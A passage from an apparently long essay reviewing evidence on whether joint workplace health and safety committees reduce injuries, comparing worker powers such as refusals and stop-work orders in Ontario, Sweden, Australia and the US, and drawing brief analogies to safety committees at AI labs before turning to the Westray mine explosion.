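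*The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (Robson, Clarke and colleagues, 2005) describes a similar pattern in hazard reports from a 1990s trial at a regional airline in Australia. One base introduced staff focus groups, regular safety meetings with managers and a confidential reporting scheme, while another introduced only the reporting scheme. Over eight months, staff at the first base filed 48 hazard reports and staff at the second filed nine. The first base probably wasn't five times as hazardous, though someone who saw only the counts might think so. Researchers can limit this problem by counting only deaths or severe injuries, which are harder to hide, but then they have far fewer cases.

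Employers who voluntarily set up safety committees tend to be keen on safety, so they may also make other changes that reduce injuries. Suppose two workshops each have 20 injuries per 1,000 workers. A new manager at one of them puts guards on the machines, which cuts the rate to 15, and sets up a committee that achieves nothing. The other workshop changes nothing. If we compared the two, the committee would appear to have cut injuries by 25 per cent, even though the guards caused the whole reduction.

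Committees can look less effective than they are if they are more common in workplaces with dangers that studies don't measure, or if they lead workers to report more injuries. They can look more effective than they are if employers who already care about safety are more likely to set them up, or if they are set up when injuries were about to fall anyway. There's no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. A law that makes committees compulsory removes part of the problem, because employers no longer choose whether to have one.

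### Ontario before and after the law

Ontario's 1979 Act, known as Bill 70 before it passed, offers that kind of test. *The Effectiveness of Bill 70 and Joint Health and Safety Committees* (Lewchuk, Robb and Walters, 1996) is probably the best evidence in favour of committees. It uses yearly records of injury claims from 1976 to 1989, taken from the province's compensation board, the public insurer that pays injured workers. The records cover 436 manufacturing workplaces and 201 retail ones. The retailers served as a comparison group because important parts of the Act, including the duty to form a committee, didn't apply to them.

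After the Act, lost-time accidents (those that keep someone off work) fell by about 18 per cent in manufacturing, after adjusting for employment, industry, union status and the general trend over time. Retail had no significant change. The effect in manufacturing grew from 1980 to 1982, as one would expect if new committees needed time to learn the job. Robson and colleagues, who report these details, rated the study as moderate quality, as they did all nine studies of safety management systems that passed their quality check.

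The 18 per cent estimate is for the whole Act, and committees were only part of it. The right to refuse dangerous work is an unlikely explanation, since Ontario had already granted it in 1977, but a tougher statute may have made managers more careful even without committees. The province was also starting to tie employers' insurance costs more closely to their claims, although only the plastics industry joined that scheme during the period.

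Another possible cause is Canada's severe recession in 1981 and 1982, which hit factories harder than shops. Layoffs often fall on the newest workers, who are also more likely to get hurt, so factories might have become somewhat safer in those years anyway. Lewchuk and colleagues controlled for the number of employees at each workplace, which should account for some of this effect but probably not all of it.

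In Ontario, lost-time accidents fell significantly where managers and workers both had some sympathy for running safety together, but compulsory committees appear to have had little effect where either side resisted. The causation may partly run the other way, because people at a plant where injuries have fallen will tend to think well of the system. But if the result is right, a legislature can require managers and workers to meet every three months and still change very little. AI lab executives who accepted a joint committee only under legal pressure would probably resemble the Ontario managers who resisted.

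### The British claim that committees halve injuries

The figure that campaigners quote most comes from a study of British factories. *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995) used data on 432 private manufacturing plants from a 1990 national survey to estimate the injury rate a plant would have under each of eight safety arrangements, all else equal. The estimated rate was 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where management handled safety alone. It was 5.7 lower, a reduction of just over half, where there was a safety committee whose employee members all came from the union.

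British officials repeated this for years. In 2003 the Health and Safety Commission accidentally overstated it, saying that union committees had half the injuries of the average organisation, when Reilly and colleagues had compared them with workplaces that had no consultation. *The Union Effect*, a briefing from the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, also cites the study. The study's other results are less favourable to unions. Reilly and colleagues estimated 4.9 fewer injuries for committees with no union-appointed members, but only 3.4 fewer for committees with some. It's hard to see why a partly union committee would do worse than both a fully union one and one with no union members, and this pattern should have been a warning that the estimates were unstable.

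Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004) tried to repeat the analysis with the same survey in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*. They couldn't match the original sorting of plants exactly, because Reilly and colleagues hadn't published all the details, but they came close, with 436 plants. Their estimates of injuries per 1,000 employees were very different:

| Who handles safety | Reilly and colleagues | Nichols and colleagues |
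|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Safety committee, union chose all employee members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Safety committee, union chose some | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Safety committee, union chose none | 5.7 | 4.1 |

The advantage of an all-union committee shrank from more than 50 per cent to about 12 per cent. None of the differences for these three types of committee was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them.

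The original analysis had 42 variables for 432 plants, or about ten plants per variable. One industry had a single plant, and two of the eight safety arrangements had only 13 plants each. With groups this small, moving a few plants between categories can change the results. In office machinery, for example, Reilly and colleagues had 18 plants and an estimated injury rate of 11.3, while Nichols and colleagues had six plants and a rate of 1.5.

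Nichols and colleagues then simplified the model, using three broad industries instead of 19 and a single category for all joint arrangements, including plants with a representative but no committee. This gave 3.4 injuries per 1,000 employees under management alone and 2.9 under joint arrangements, a reduction of about 15 per cent that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they ran a similar model on 288 plants from the 1998 survey, which used a broader definition of injury, the rate was 16.3 under management alone and 0.7 lower under joint arrangements. We can learn almost nothing from a 4 per cent difference in a sample of that size.

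Nichols and colleagues also tried to correct for the tendency of dangerous plants to form committees. In 1990 only workplaces with a recognised union had a legal right to demand a committee, so the effects of unions, committees and danger were hard to separate, and Reilly and colleagues hadn't tested for this. For the 1998 data, Nichols and colleagues predicted whether each plant would have joint arrangements from its average pay and other characteristics, then used that prediction in place of what the plant actually had. With this correction, joint arrangements reduced the injury rate from 36 per 1,000 to 26, a statistically significant drop of more than a quarter.

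There are two reasons to doubt this apparently strong support for committees. The method works only if pay is related to injuries only through safety arrangements, but dangerous jobs sometimes pay extra. Both predicted rates are also far above the 16 per 1,000 that the survey recorded for manufacturing as a whole. Nichols and colleagues didn't rely on the result, because most of their other tests hadn't shown the same thing.

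Other researchers who used the 1998 survey disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Fenn and Ashby, whose 2001 analysis covered all industries, found more reported injuries and illnesses in workplaces with unions and joint arrangements. The survey doesn't show whether this is because committees encourage workers to report, as in the warehouse example, or because dangerous workplaces form committees that then do nothing.

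Nichols and colleagues concluded that employers shouldn't leave safety to management alone, but that the data couldn't support anything more precise. Even this general conclusion is slightly stronger than their results justify.

### American state mandates

Several American states made joint committees compulsory in the early 1990s, when the cost of compensating injured workers was rising fast. Smitha and colleagues compared manufacturing injury rates in 42 states from 1992 to 1997. For each industry in each state, they calculated the share of workers covered by a committee requirement, and they adjusted for unemployment, union membership, workers' ages, firm size, inspections and compensation rules. Injuries that led to lost or restricted workdays were less common where the requirement covered a larger share of workers. If there were no relationship, a result this strong would occur by chance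 about once in 700 attempts.

That calculation probably overstates how certain the result is. Smitha and colleagues had 3,286 observations, but a state's committee law applies to many of its industries at once and tends to stay in force from year to year, so the evidence rests on differences between a few dozen states. The states with committee laws may also have been unusual in other ways. For example, Smitha and colleagues noted that some states may have passed safety laws because their injury rates were high, which would tend to hide some of the laws' benefit.

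Reporting is a problem here too. States where injured workers had to wait longer for compensation recorded fewer injuries, probably because workers with minor injuries saw no point in making a claim.

A committee might help even without persuading management, by strengthening the enforcement of safety law. Oregon made committees compulsory in 1991. According to inspection records for the two years before and after the change, enforcement strengthened considerably at unionised workplaces but only slightly at non-union ones. Worker representatives who have a union are presumably more willing to call an inspector and more likely to know what to show one.

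These records measure enforcement, though, not injuries, so linking the two requires separate evidence. A systematic review by the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, found strong evidence that inspections ending in a citation or penalty reduce injuries. The mere possibility of an inspection had less effect. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out that Oregon would have increased enforcement in those years without committees, although that wouldn't easily explain why enforcement rose so much more in union workplaces.

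### Pennsylvania's insurance discount

Since 1994, Pennsylvania has given firms a 5 per cent discount on their workers' compensation insurance if they have a state-certified joint committee, rather than requiring them to have one. Liu, Burns and colleagues (2010) evaluated the scheme in *The Pennsylvania certified safety committee program*, using injury claims from 1998 to 2005, employment records and the state's audits of the committees.

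The firms that joined were larger than those that didn't, had higher injury rates, worked in riskier industries and were less likely to have a union, so a direct comparison of the two groups would have been nearly useless. Liu and colleagues instead used propensity score matching, which estimates how likely each firm was to join based on its known characteristics, then compares firms that joined with similarly likely firms that didn't. Injury rates fell no more at the participating firms than at their matches.

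However, injuries fell further at participating firms that audits found to comply well with the scheme's rules than at those that complied poorly. Injuries also fell at firms that trained their committee members, as the rules required. But so many firms ignored this and other rules that the scheme had no detectable effect overall. In their 2008 working paper, Liu and colleagues concluded that the scheme probably does prevent injuries when carried out properly.

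They may be right, and Yassi and colleagues also identified training as one of the conditions. However, firms chose whether to comply. Managers who train the committee probably also take other safety measures, such as repairing equipment, so keen employers could again explain the difference, this time among firms within the scheme. The matched comparison guards against this better than the comparison by compliance, and it showed no effect.

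Later figures, from the Pennsylvania Compensation Rating Bureau's *Certified Safety Committee Program 2025 Analysis of Experience* (2026), give the scheme no more support. They cover insurance policies from 2006 to 2022. Participating employers got a discount of about $5 for every $100 of standard premium, but their claims would have justified a surcharge of $2, and by 2022 a surcharge of $4. The gap between participants and other employers has widened since 2014.

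These figures don't show that committees cause injuries. The bureau didn't match participants with similar firms, and participants are much larger than average, paying about $94,500 in premiums compared with $11,100 for all eligible employers. The bureau also compared the cost of claims with premiums, which already reflect an employer's past claims. If a committee had permanently cut injuries in 2000, its employer would have been paying a lower premium by 2010, and the comparison would no longer show the benefit. But if certified committees were steadily making workplaces safer, one would expect some sign of it in 17 years of claims. It is also odd for insurers to keep giving participants a discount that their claims don't justify.

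### What separates one committee from another, and what it costs

*Characteristics of effective health and safety committees* (Morse, Bracker and colleagues, 2013) examined differences among workplaces that already had committees. The study surveyed 380 committee members at 176 manufacturing workplaces and compared their answers with injury claims. Injury rates were lower where the committee's action items were completed quickly, where the committee focused on ergonomics (fitting tasks and equipment to the people who use them), and where it planned safety training.

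Morse and colleagues found that the most telling sign of danger was disagreement between the managers and hourly workers on a committee about how safe the workplace was. The further apart their survey answers were, the higher the injury rate tended to be. This fits the Ontario finding that committees worked where both sides accepted them. It also suggests that any employer, including an AI lab, could easily check for danger by asking the two sides of the committee separately how safe things are and comparing their answers. The survey can't show whether disagreement leads to injuries or injuries lead to disagreement, and a safe plant may fix problems quickly just because it has fewer of them.

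Morse and colleagues also worked out what a committee costs. The average one had 8.7 members, who together spent 1,167 hours a year on its business, or roughly two and a half hours a week each. Their time was worth about $40,500 a year. At a factory with 20 lost-time injuries a year, a committee that prevented 18 per cent of them, as in Ontario's manufacturing plants, would cost the employer about $11,000 for each injury avoided. If it prevented 5 per cent, or one injury a year, the cost would be $40,500 per injury. Some serious injuries cost more than that in medical bills and lost wages alone, so even a committee with a small effect could be worth having.

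### The newer evidence

No study after 2010 appears to have measured committees' effect on injury rates with a design as strong as the matched comparison in Pennsylvania, even though governments have continued to require committees and economists now have better methods for studying such laws.

The most recent broad survey, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), doesn't list joint committees among its types of intervention, though some of the reviews of mixed measures it includes may touch on them. The research group RAND Europe carried out the survey, which covers 53 existing reviews. Twelve were about education and training, and twelve were about protective equipment and other ways to reduce exposure. Others dealt with technology, safety culture, health programmes or the way supervisors manage. The survey leaves out the realist review by Yassi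 and colleagues because it includes only reviews from 2015 onwards.

The evidence on joint committees is weak, but so is much of the research on workplace safety. In one group of 90 safety training evaluations, only three measured accidents or injuries, and most studies relied on indirect measures such as attitudes or knowledge. Lloyd's Register Foundation found the research too sparse and too varied in quality for firm conclusions, and it reached no conclusion about committees. There was some evidence that legislation can reduce injuries and deaths, which is consistent with the Ontario result.

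### How large an effect to expect

A compulsory joint committee probably reduces injuries by about 5 to 10 per cent on average, but it may well have no effect. This range is a judgement rather than a calculation, because the studies count different injuries in different ways. The 18 per cent reduction in Ontario is for a whole statute, not just its committees, and comes from the sector where the statute applied most fully. The simpler British models estimated reductions of 15 per cent in one survey and 4 per cent in another, neither of them statistically significant. Pennsylvania's voluntary scheme showed no overall reduction.

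Joint committees could plausibly reduce injuries by 15 to 20 per cent under good conditions. Members need training and information, managers and workers both have to want the committee to work, and somebody has to fix the problems it finds without much delay. A union or an effective inspectorate probably helps. If management or the workforce resists, a committee probably does very little. No reliable study supports the claim that committees halve injuries.

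This evidence supports Ferreras only modestly. It suggests that workers' knowledge can make a workplace somewhat safer, but the committees in these studies mostly advised management and could not overrule it, so the studies are a poor test of the veto she wants. Managers who doubt that committees help can fairly cite the Pennsylvania evidence, but they should also explain why injuries fell at firms that followed the rules.

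The percentages won't carry over to an AI lab. A factory committee can count injuries each year to learn whether new machine guards are working, while a lab committee concerned with engineered pandemics will hopefully never have any to count. The conditions that make a committee effective seem more likely to carry over. In Pennsylvania, employers got their discount even when their committees were untrained and did little good. A lab's committee would probably do about as little good if management neither trained it nor acted on its findings.

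## Which powers make a committee effective?

The realist review by Yassi and colleagues concluded that a joint committee needs enough power to carry out its mandate, but left open which powers it needs. Nobody seems to have compared injury rates under different sets of powers, so the best available approach is to examine how each power works and what happens when people use it.

Safety laws in various countries give workers and their representatives roughly seven kinds of power, from weakest to strongest:

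| Power | What the employer must do | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Hand over hazard data and test results | An inspector |
| Consultation | Ask for views before deciding | The employer, though an inspector can insist on the asking |
| Inspection right | Let the representative look | An inspector |
| Recommendation that needs an answer | Reply, with reasons if the answer is no | The employer in Ontario, the safety authority in Sweden |
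| Improvement notice | Fix the hazard by a date, or ask for a review | An inspector |
| Work refusal | Investigate, and excuse that worker from the task meanwhile | An inspector |
| Stop-work power | Halt the task for everyone | An inspector or the safety authority |

The powers are ordered by how much trouble each can cause an employer who disagrees, which is a poor guide to how much good each does. Their benefit seems to depend more on how quickly an outsider rules on a disagreement and what happens to the work in the meantime.

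### Powers that leave the decision with the employer

A right to information matters because representatives can't argue about air-sampling results they haven't seen. It's also the easiest right to enforce. If an Ontario employer withholds a test report, an inspector can order the employer to release it without deciding whether the air is safe.

Consultation is harder to enforce, because an employer can hold the meeting after making up its mind. According to the Swedish brochure *Skyddsombud*, safety representatives have a part in planning anything that affects the working environment, such as an office move, a reorganisation or the use of a dangerous substance. Ontario's law also appears to call for active consultation. But Hall and Tucker studied COVID-19 planning for the province's hospital, care-home and education workers and found that employers had made little effort, and in some cases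 none, to involve workers or their unions meaningfully.

WorkSafe calls participation shallow when managers inform or consult workers but keep every decision for themselves. Shallow participation is far more common than deep participation, in which workers can change how the work is done. It can also do damage, because people who have sat through a token consultation are less likely to take part in a real one.

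An inspection right lets representatives find hazards that nobody has reported. Under Australian law, they can inspect their part of the workplace after giving reasonable notice, or without notice if there has just been an accident or there is an immediate serious risk. Sweden has about 1,500 regional representatives, who cover workplaces that have no representative of their own. They can enter only if the union has a member there and the site has no safety committee, according to Daver (2026), *IF Metall backar om portade skyddsombud*. Three government inquiries since 2007 have supported widening their access, but parliament has repeatedly voted it down. In November 2026, the manufacturing union IF Metall stopped trying, for now, to win wider access through its collective agreements and said it would look into changing the law instead. A firm with a union agreement but no union members can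 therefore still turn the regional representative away, though its workers may well need one more than most.

When an Ontario employer rejects a committee's recommendation, a committee member can call an inspector, who will mainly check whether the employer has broken the law. Sweden gives representatives stronger powers. A representative can ask the employer for a specific improvement or for an investigation of a suspected hazard. *Begäran om åtgärder*, a guide from the civil service union Fackförbundet ST, quotes the rule, which requires the employer to confirm the request in writing at once and answer without delay. If the employer doesn't answer, or doesn't act within a reasonable time, the representative can take the request to the national safety authority, which must consider issuing an order or a ban.

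In the furniture plant with the failing dust extraction, an Ontario committee would end up with a letter explaining why management disagrees, while a Swedish representative could get the authority to make a decision on the dust itself. Giving Ontario committees the same power looks like the least burdensome improvement to their model, because an employer with good reasons for refusing would only have to repeat them to the authority.

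### Improvement notices in Australia

Most of Australia follows a model Work Health and Safety Act from 2011, and Victoria has its own similar law. Workers elect safety representatives, who gain two extra powers after completing an approved training course, one of which is to issue provisional improvement notices.

The representative must consult the employer first. If that fails, and the representative reasonably believes that the employer is breaking the Act, the representative can issue a notice that names the breach and sets a date for fixing it, at least eight days away. The employer then has seven days to ask the regulator to send an inspector. The request suspends the notice until the inspector confirms, changes or cancels it. An employer who neither requests an inspector nor fixes the problem commits an offence.

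In Ontario, worker representatives have to persuade someone else to act. In Australia, they can issue a notice that requires the employer to either fix the problem or call in an inspector to dispute it. Many managers would presumably rather repair a fan than call in an inspector, so many notices should get problems fixed without any official finding out about them.

A notice requires a breach of the law, but it can still cover some new hazards that no regulation mentions, because the Act also contains a general duty to keep people safe so far as is reasonably practicable.

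### A work refusal in Ontario, step by step

Suppose a press operator in an Ontario factory notices that her machine keeps running when its guard is open. The Government of Ontario's *The right to refuse work* describes what should happen next.

1. The operator tells her supervisor straight away that she is refusing the work, and why. She needs only "reason to believe" that the machine is likely to endanger her or another worker. She waits in a safe place near the press.
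2. The supervisor investigates immediately, with the operator and a worker representative present. If possible, the representative should be a certified member, meaning a committee member with special safety training. The ministry regards the operator as being at work during this stage, so the employer owes her normal wages. It pays the representative too.
3. If the supervisor repairs the guard and the operator is satisfied, she goes back to work. No official need ever know.
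4. If she still has reasonable grounds to think the press is dangerous, she can go on refusing. She or the employer, or someone acting for either, must then call a government inspector.
5. While everyone waits, the employer can give her other reasonable work. If there isn't any, it can give her "other directions", which presumably include going home. The ministry's guide promises her wages only for the first stage, so she could lose money here. The representative still gets paid.
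6. The employer can also ask a colleague to run the press. It has to tell the colleague, in front of a worker representative, that the operator refused and what her reasons were. The colleague has the same right to refuse.
7. The inspector investigates in the company of the operator, a manager and the worker representative, then rules in writing on whether the press is likely to endanger anyone. If it is, the inspector will typically order the employer to fix it. If it isn't, she has to go back to work.

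The losing side can appeal an inspector's decision to the Ontario Labour Relations Board, a tribunal. KPMG's *OLRB clarifies rules around refusing unsafe work* (2024) describes three teachers who refused to work because they didn't feel safe around a particular student. An inspector found no basis for any of the refusals, but the board upheld two of them on appeal. The ministry had put much weight on the fact that the teachers couldn't at first explain why the work was unsafe. Workers are asked to give reasons on the spot, so this procedure puts people who sense a danger before they can describe it at a disadvantage.

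Some workers have a narrower right to refuse dangerous work. The Law of Work, a site on Canadian labour law, explains that police officers, firefighters, hospital staff and certain others can't refuse when the danger is a normal part of the job or when refusing would directly endanger someone else.

Step 6 is the odd part of the procedure. A refusal removes one worker from the machine, but the employer can keep the machine running if it finds someone else willing to run it. The warning to the second worker matters a lot because nothing else stops the employer from quietly asking one worker after another until it finds someone who hasn't heard about the refusal.

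### Stopping work for everyone

Ontario has a stop-work power, but in most cases a worker representative can't use it alone. Two certified members, one for the workers and one for management, must agree that the employer is breaking the Act or its regulations, that the breach endangers a worker, and that any delay could do serious harm. The employer must then stop the work at once, and only the two members or an inspector can lift the order. If the members disagree, either can call an inspector, and the work continues until the inspector decides.

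A single certified member can stop work only if the employer has agreed to this in writing, or if the Labour Relations Board has imposed the arrangement for a period after finding that the joint procedure won't protect the workers. Members can therefore get this power most easily from employers who already take safety seriously. Elsewhere, someone must first win a case before the Board.

In Sweden, a single safety representative can suspend dangerous work. The danger to life or health must be serious and immediate, but no rule has to have been broken, according to *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, a guide from Arbetsmiljöverket, the national safety authority. The representative tells the employer, aloud or in writing, that the work is suspended, and keeps a written record of the reasons. If the employer agrees about the danger, they fix it together, and work restarts when the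 representative accepts that it is safe. If the employer disagrees, it calls the authority. An inspector normally comes the same day or the next, though the authority sometimes decides by phone. The authority then either bans the work or lets it resume immediately. Both sides can appeal to a court within three weeks.

Swedish law protects safety representatives from claims for damages if they order a stop that turns out to be mistaken. Without that protection, hardly anybody would dare to halt a steelworks.

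Australia's version, the second power that comes with training, lies somewhere between the two. A trained representative can direct the workers they represent to stop work if there is reasonable concern about a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard. The representative must first try to settle the matter with the employer, unless the danger is too urgent. The workers keep their pay, the employer can move them to other safe work, and either side can call in an inspector.

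These regimes differ most in who suffers from delay. When a Swedish representative stops a crane, the employer loses money every hour and has a strong reason to call the authority quickly. When an Ontario worker refuses to operate the crane, the employer can assign someone else to it and has much less reason to hurry, while the worker who refused waits without a promise of wages.

### The American rules

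American workers get much less. In July 1974 two maintenance men at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen below an overhead conveyor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. Their foreman sent them off without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company put written reprimands in their files.

In Whirlpool v. Marshall (1980), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal regulation that protects workers who refuse dangerous work. The worker must refuse in good faith, and the danger of death or serious injury must be one that a reasonable person would see as real. There must also be too little time to get the hazard fixed through normal channels, and the worker must, where possible, have asked the employer to fix it first. The regulation forbids employers from punishing workers for refusing but doesn't oblige them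 to pay for the hours not worked.

In the United States, a worker who refuses dangerous work has no representative to support them, and no inspector has to come and rule on the refusal. If the employer punishes the worker, the worker has thirty days to complain to the Department of Labor, and under the Occupational Safety and Health Act only the department can take the employer to court. Workers at Whirlpool refused to step onto a screen they considered unsafe in 1974, and the Supreme Court ruled on their case in 1980. A worker deciding whether to refuse has to guess what a judge will think of the decision years later.

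(Labour law separately protects employees who walk out together over dangerous conditions, with or without a union, though that comes with limits of its own.)

Swedish safety representatives, who are workers themselves, can order dangerous work to stop. In the United States, federal inspectors usually can't do this on their own authority. Outside mining, the Labor Department has to ask a federal court for an order.

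### How often people use them

Formal refusals are rare. The Government of Ontario counted between 114 and 213 a year in the industrial sector from 2012–13 to 2016–17. Over the same five years it received 35,868 safety complaints, about 43 for every refusal. In Manitoba, a much smaller province, workers reported five refusals between April and mid-August 2024, according to the Government of Manitoba's *Workplace Enforcement Activity*.

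These counts miss most refusals, because one that is settled at the first stage, for example by repairing a guard, need never reach the ministry. *Developing Performance Indicators for Alberta's Internal Responsibility System* (Barnetson, Foster and Matsunaga-Turnbull, 2018) reports an online poll of 2,000 Alberta workers, 159 of whom said they had refused unsafe work at least once in the previous year. Alberta had more than two million workers, so if the sample was typical, over 150,000 people refused unsafe work that year. Many of these refusals were probably no more than an argument with a supervisor, but the official figures still cover only the small share of disputes that were not settled on the spot.

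Contested stops are also uncommon in Sweden. Aktuellt i Politiken's *Över 1 000 strider om skyddsombudsstopp* reports that employers asked the authority to lift a stop more than 1,000 times over several years. Sweden has about 96,000 safety representatives, according to union figures compiled in Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024). Even if all those disputes had happened in a single year, there would have been roughly one for every hundred representatives. The count of disputes excludes stops that employers accepted, because those are not reported to the authority.

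Ontario's yearly table of reported events has no entry for work stoppages by committee members, and Australia doesn't appear to publish a national count of the notices or directions its safety representatives issue.

Figures on how often inspectors side with the worker are even scarcer, and the best-known come from the start of the pandemic. Ontario's labour ministry received 172 refusal notices in March 2020, 65 in April and 29 in May. Canadian HR Reporter's *When the requirements are not met* reports that by June the ministry had upheld one refusal related to COVID-19.

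The figure of one in almost 300 doesn't mean that inspectors examined all those workplaces and found them safe. The total seems to include refusals on other grounds. A ministry spokesperson said employers and workers often settle these matters without an order. The ministry also reclassified many refusals as complaints, including those from hospital staff and others with the narrower right to refuse. Inspectors issued 23 stop-work orders related to COVID-19 in the same period, so they did find some of the danger workers feared.

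The ministry's test was also strict. PressProgress' *Ontario’s Ministry of Labour Says Workers Can’t Refuse Work Until COVID-19 Appears* (2020) reported that the ministry required "an actual endangerment, not a theoretical circumstance". Workers could refuse work over COVID-19 only if the virus was already in the building, not merely because their employer ignored distancing. Stephanie Premji, a labour studies professor at McMaster University, thought this was too strict and suspected that officials take visible, immediate risks more seriously than invisible ones. Some investigations took days, and the ministry said others might take months.

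Requiring that a hazard be present is reasonable for a loose guard on a press but makes much less sense for an infection, because by the time anyone can prove that the virus is there, people have caught it. A researcher's fear that a model might help somebody make a weapon next year wouldn't meet this requirement either.

### Why workers rarely refuse

About 16 per cent of the 2,000 workers in the Alberta poll had faced unsafe work in the past year. Barnetson and colleagues estimate that these workers refused it only about a third of the time, even though Alberta law at the time required them to.

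Across the whole sample, 79 per cent of workers knew they could refuse unsafe work, but in a group of 50 who had failed to refuse it, only 30 per cent knew. Awareness was also lower among workers who routinely faced seven or more hazards than among those who faced a few.

Those who did refuse had mixed results at best. 24 per cent said a supervisor had made the work safer, 28 per cent said the supervisor had found someone else to do it, and 34 per cent ended up doing the unsafe work themselves. One in five said the employer had punished them. (Respondents could choose more than one answer, and six people said the employer had both fixed the problem and punished them for raising it.) These are the workers' own accounts, and nobody checked whether the work was as dangerous as they thought. But even a few such stories can discourage their coworkers from speaking up.

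Tribunals haven't given workers much reassurance that they can refuse unsafe work without being punished. In *When Can an Employee Refuse Unsafe Work and Expect to Be Protected*, Harcourt and Harcourt (2000) examined 272 Canadian rulings on workers whose employers had disciplined them for refusing. They found that workers had to meet many rigid conditions to win protection, which was consistent with their suspicion that the boards put management's right to manage first. More recent results are also discouraging, with workers winning only eight of the 47 retaliation complaints that Ontario's Labour Relations Board decided after a hearing in 2017–18. Most complaints are settled before a hearing.

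Complaining to the ministry is much easier than refusing work. A worker who complains can keep working and may be able to stay anonymous, while one who refuses has to stop work and explain herself to her boss. That alone could explain much of the 43-to-1 ratio.

### A threat that works, or a right nobody dares to use?

The low numbers may mean that these powers work well. Employers know that workers can refuse work and that representatives can stop the job, so they may fix hazards before either happens. But the numbers would also be low if workers were too frightened to use the powers.

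Inspection results can help distinguish the two readings. If the threat worked well, inspectors should find few workplaces dangerous enough to stop the job. In 2015–16, according to the Government of Ontario, its inspectors made 41,976 unprompted visits across all sectors and issued 4,319 stop-work orders, or about one for every ten visits. The ministry counted 213 refusals in the industrial sector that year. Manitoba's inspectors issued 174 stop-work orders during the same months in which workers reported five refusals. The gap is partly due to inspectors targeting dangerous sites and noticing hazards that workers miss. But it's too wide to fit comfortably with the idea that employers are fixing everything in advance.

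Manitoba also recorded 22 alleged cases of retaliation, compared with those five refusals. The two numbers don't describe the same people, since a worker can suffer retaliation for using any safety right, but they do suggest that the fear of retaliation has some basis.

Fear and ignorance seem to explain more about individual refusals than deterrence does. This is less clear when workers have support. In Alberta, 36 per cent of union members who refused said that the employer had made the work safer, compared with 15 per cent of other workers. Alberta had almost no compulsory joint committees in 2017, so many of those refusers would have had no representative to call. That makes Alberta close to a worst case, and Ontario's procedure, which involves a representative from the start, may well do better. WorkSafe reviewed research from several countries and similarly concluded that workers often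 fear the consequences of dealing with management on their own and need an outside party, such as a union or a regulator, to back them in a dispute.

The optimistic reading is most plausible in Sweden. Representatives there usually have a union behind them, get a ruling within a day or so, and face no penalty for a mistaken stop. Employers have good reason to take a threatened stop seriously. Even so, in focus groups that Arbetsmiljöverket commissioned, union participants said that people hesitate to become representatives because they're afraid of falling out with their manager and colleagues, or because their jobs are insecure. The participants were experienced union and employer officials, so this is second-hand evidence about the people who stayed away. But it suggests that giving representatives a strong power may only move the problem to an earlier point, where fear keeps workers from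 volunteering for the role rather than from stopping work.

This suggests giving the strongest powers to representatives and relying less on individual courage. A refusal ranks higher on the ladder than an improvement notice, but the notice is probably more useful in practice. It comes from a trained representative who has colleagues' support, it applies to the hazard no matter who is on shift, and the employer has to respond.

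### Would representatives use a stop as a bargaining weapon?

Employers have long objected that a union could use a committee's powers to win higher pay, for example by claiming to have found a grave safety problem the week before negotiations. When the US Congress debated its workplace safety law in 1970, critics called a proposal to pay workers who refused dangerous tasks "strike with pay", and Congress dropped it.

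The objection is plausible, and some supporters of refusal partly agree with it. *COVID-19 and the right to refuse unsafe work*, an article in the Canadian activist magazine Spring Magazine, describes a refusal as "like a one-person strike" and notes that collective refusals have shut whole sites, including Chrysler's assembly plant in Windsor, Ontario.

If this kind of abuse were common, though, there should be many more refusals and stoppages. Ontario's entire industrial sector had about three or four reported refusals a week even in its busiest year. In Sweden, where one representative can stop a whole job without a manager's consent, there is less than one contested stop per hundred representatives a year.

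The timing of Ontario's pandemic work refusals suggests that workers were frightened, not misusing the power to refuse. Refusals peaked in March 2020, when the virus arrived, and fell by more than four-fifths by May, with no obvious relation to anyone's contract talks. Only one of almost 300 refusals succeeded, but this is weak evidence of misuse because most of the failures probably reflect a test that hardly any infection risk could pass.

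The objection is harder to answer when the stop-work power goes unused. If the threat of using it can lead an employer to fix a crane, it can also lead the same employer to improve a pay offer. Anyone who cites rare use of the power as proof that the threat works has to accept this possibility too. Neither bargain would appear in any count of stoppages, so published figures can't settle how often the threat affects pay.

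The laws contain some protection against misuse of these powers. In Ontario, an employer who thinks a certified member stopped work recklessly or in bad faith has thirty days to complain to the Labour Relations Board, which can take away the member's certification. Workers can use the same procedure against a certified member who should have stopped the work and didn't. Australia can disqualify representatives who use their powers for an improper purpose.

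Sweden's fast ruling is probably a better safeguard than either, because bad faith is hard to prove and it is comparatively easy to check whether a machine is safe. If a representative invents a danger, an inspector will usually arrive by the next day, and work restarts as soon as the inspector disagrees. The employer loses a day's production, which would be a nuisance in an office but very expensive on a car assembly line.

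## How joint committees fail

A joint committee can meet every quarter and keep its minutes in order without making the work any safer. The causes are usually fairly ordinary. Management picks the worker members, keeps data from them, or stops answering their recommendations. Meetings drift to trivial matters because those are easier to settle, or members keep quiet because they fear for their jobs. In the worst cases, the committee exists mainly so that the employer can say it has one.

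Several of these happened together at Westray, a Canadian coal mine, and a public inquiry later heard 76 days of testimony about it.

### Westray

On 9 May 1992, an explosion at the Westray mine in Pictou County, Nova Scotia, killed 26 miners. The mine had officially opened eight months earlier. Provincial politicians who wanted the jobs had strongly supported its owner, Curragh Resources. Nova Scotia had adopted Ham's internal responsibility system in the 1980s, and provincial law required a joint committee at a mine of this size.

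Sparks from a coal-cutting machine most probably caused the Westray explosion by lighting methane near the roof. The burning gas then set off coal dust, and the dust explosion ran through the whole mine in seconds. Mine operators had known for decades how to prevent this. Good ventilation clears the methane, and stonedusting (spreading powdered rock over the coal dust) stops the dust from exploding. Nova Scotia Labour and Workforce Development's *The Westray Story*, the inquiry's own summary, says that volunteers did the stonedusting occasionally, on overtime after twelve-hour shifts. It concludes that with proper ventilation, dust control and training, the sparks would have faded harmlessly.

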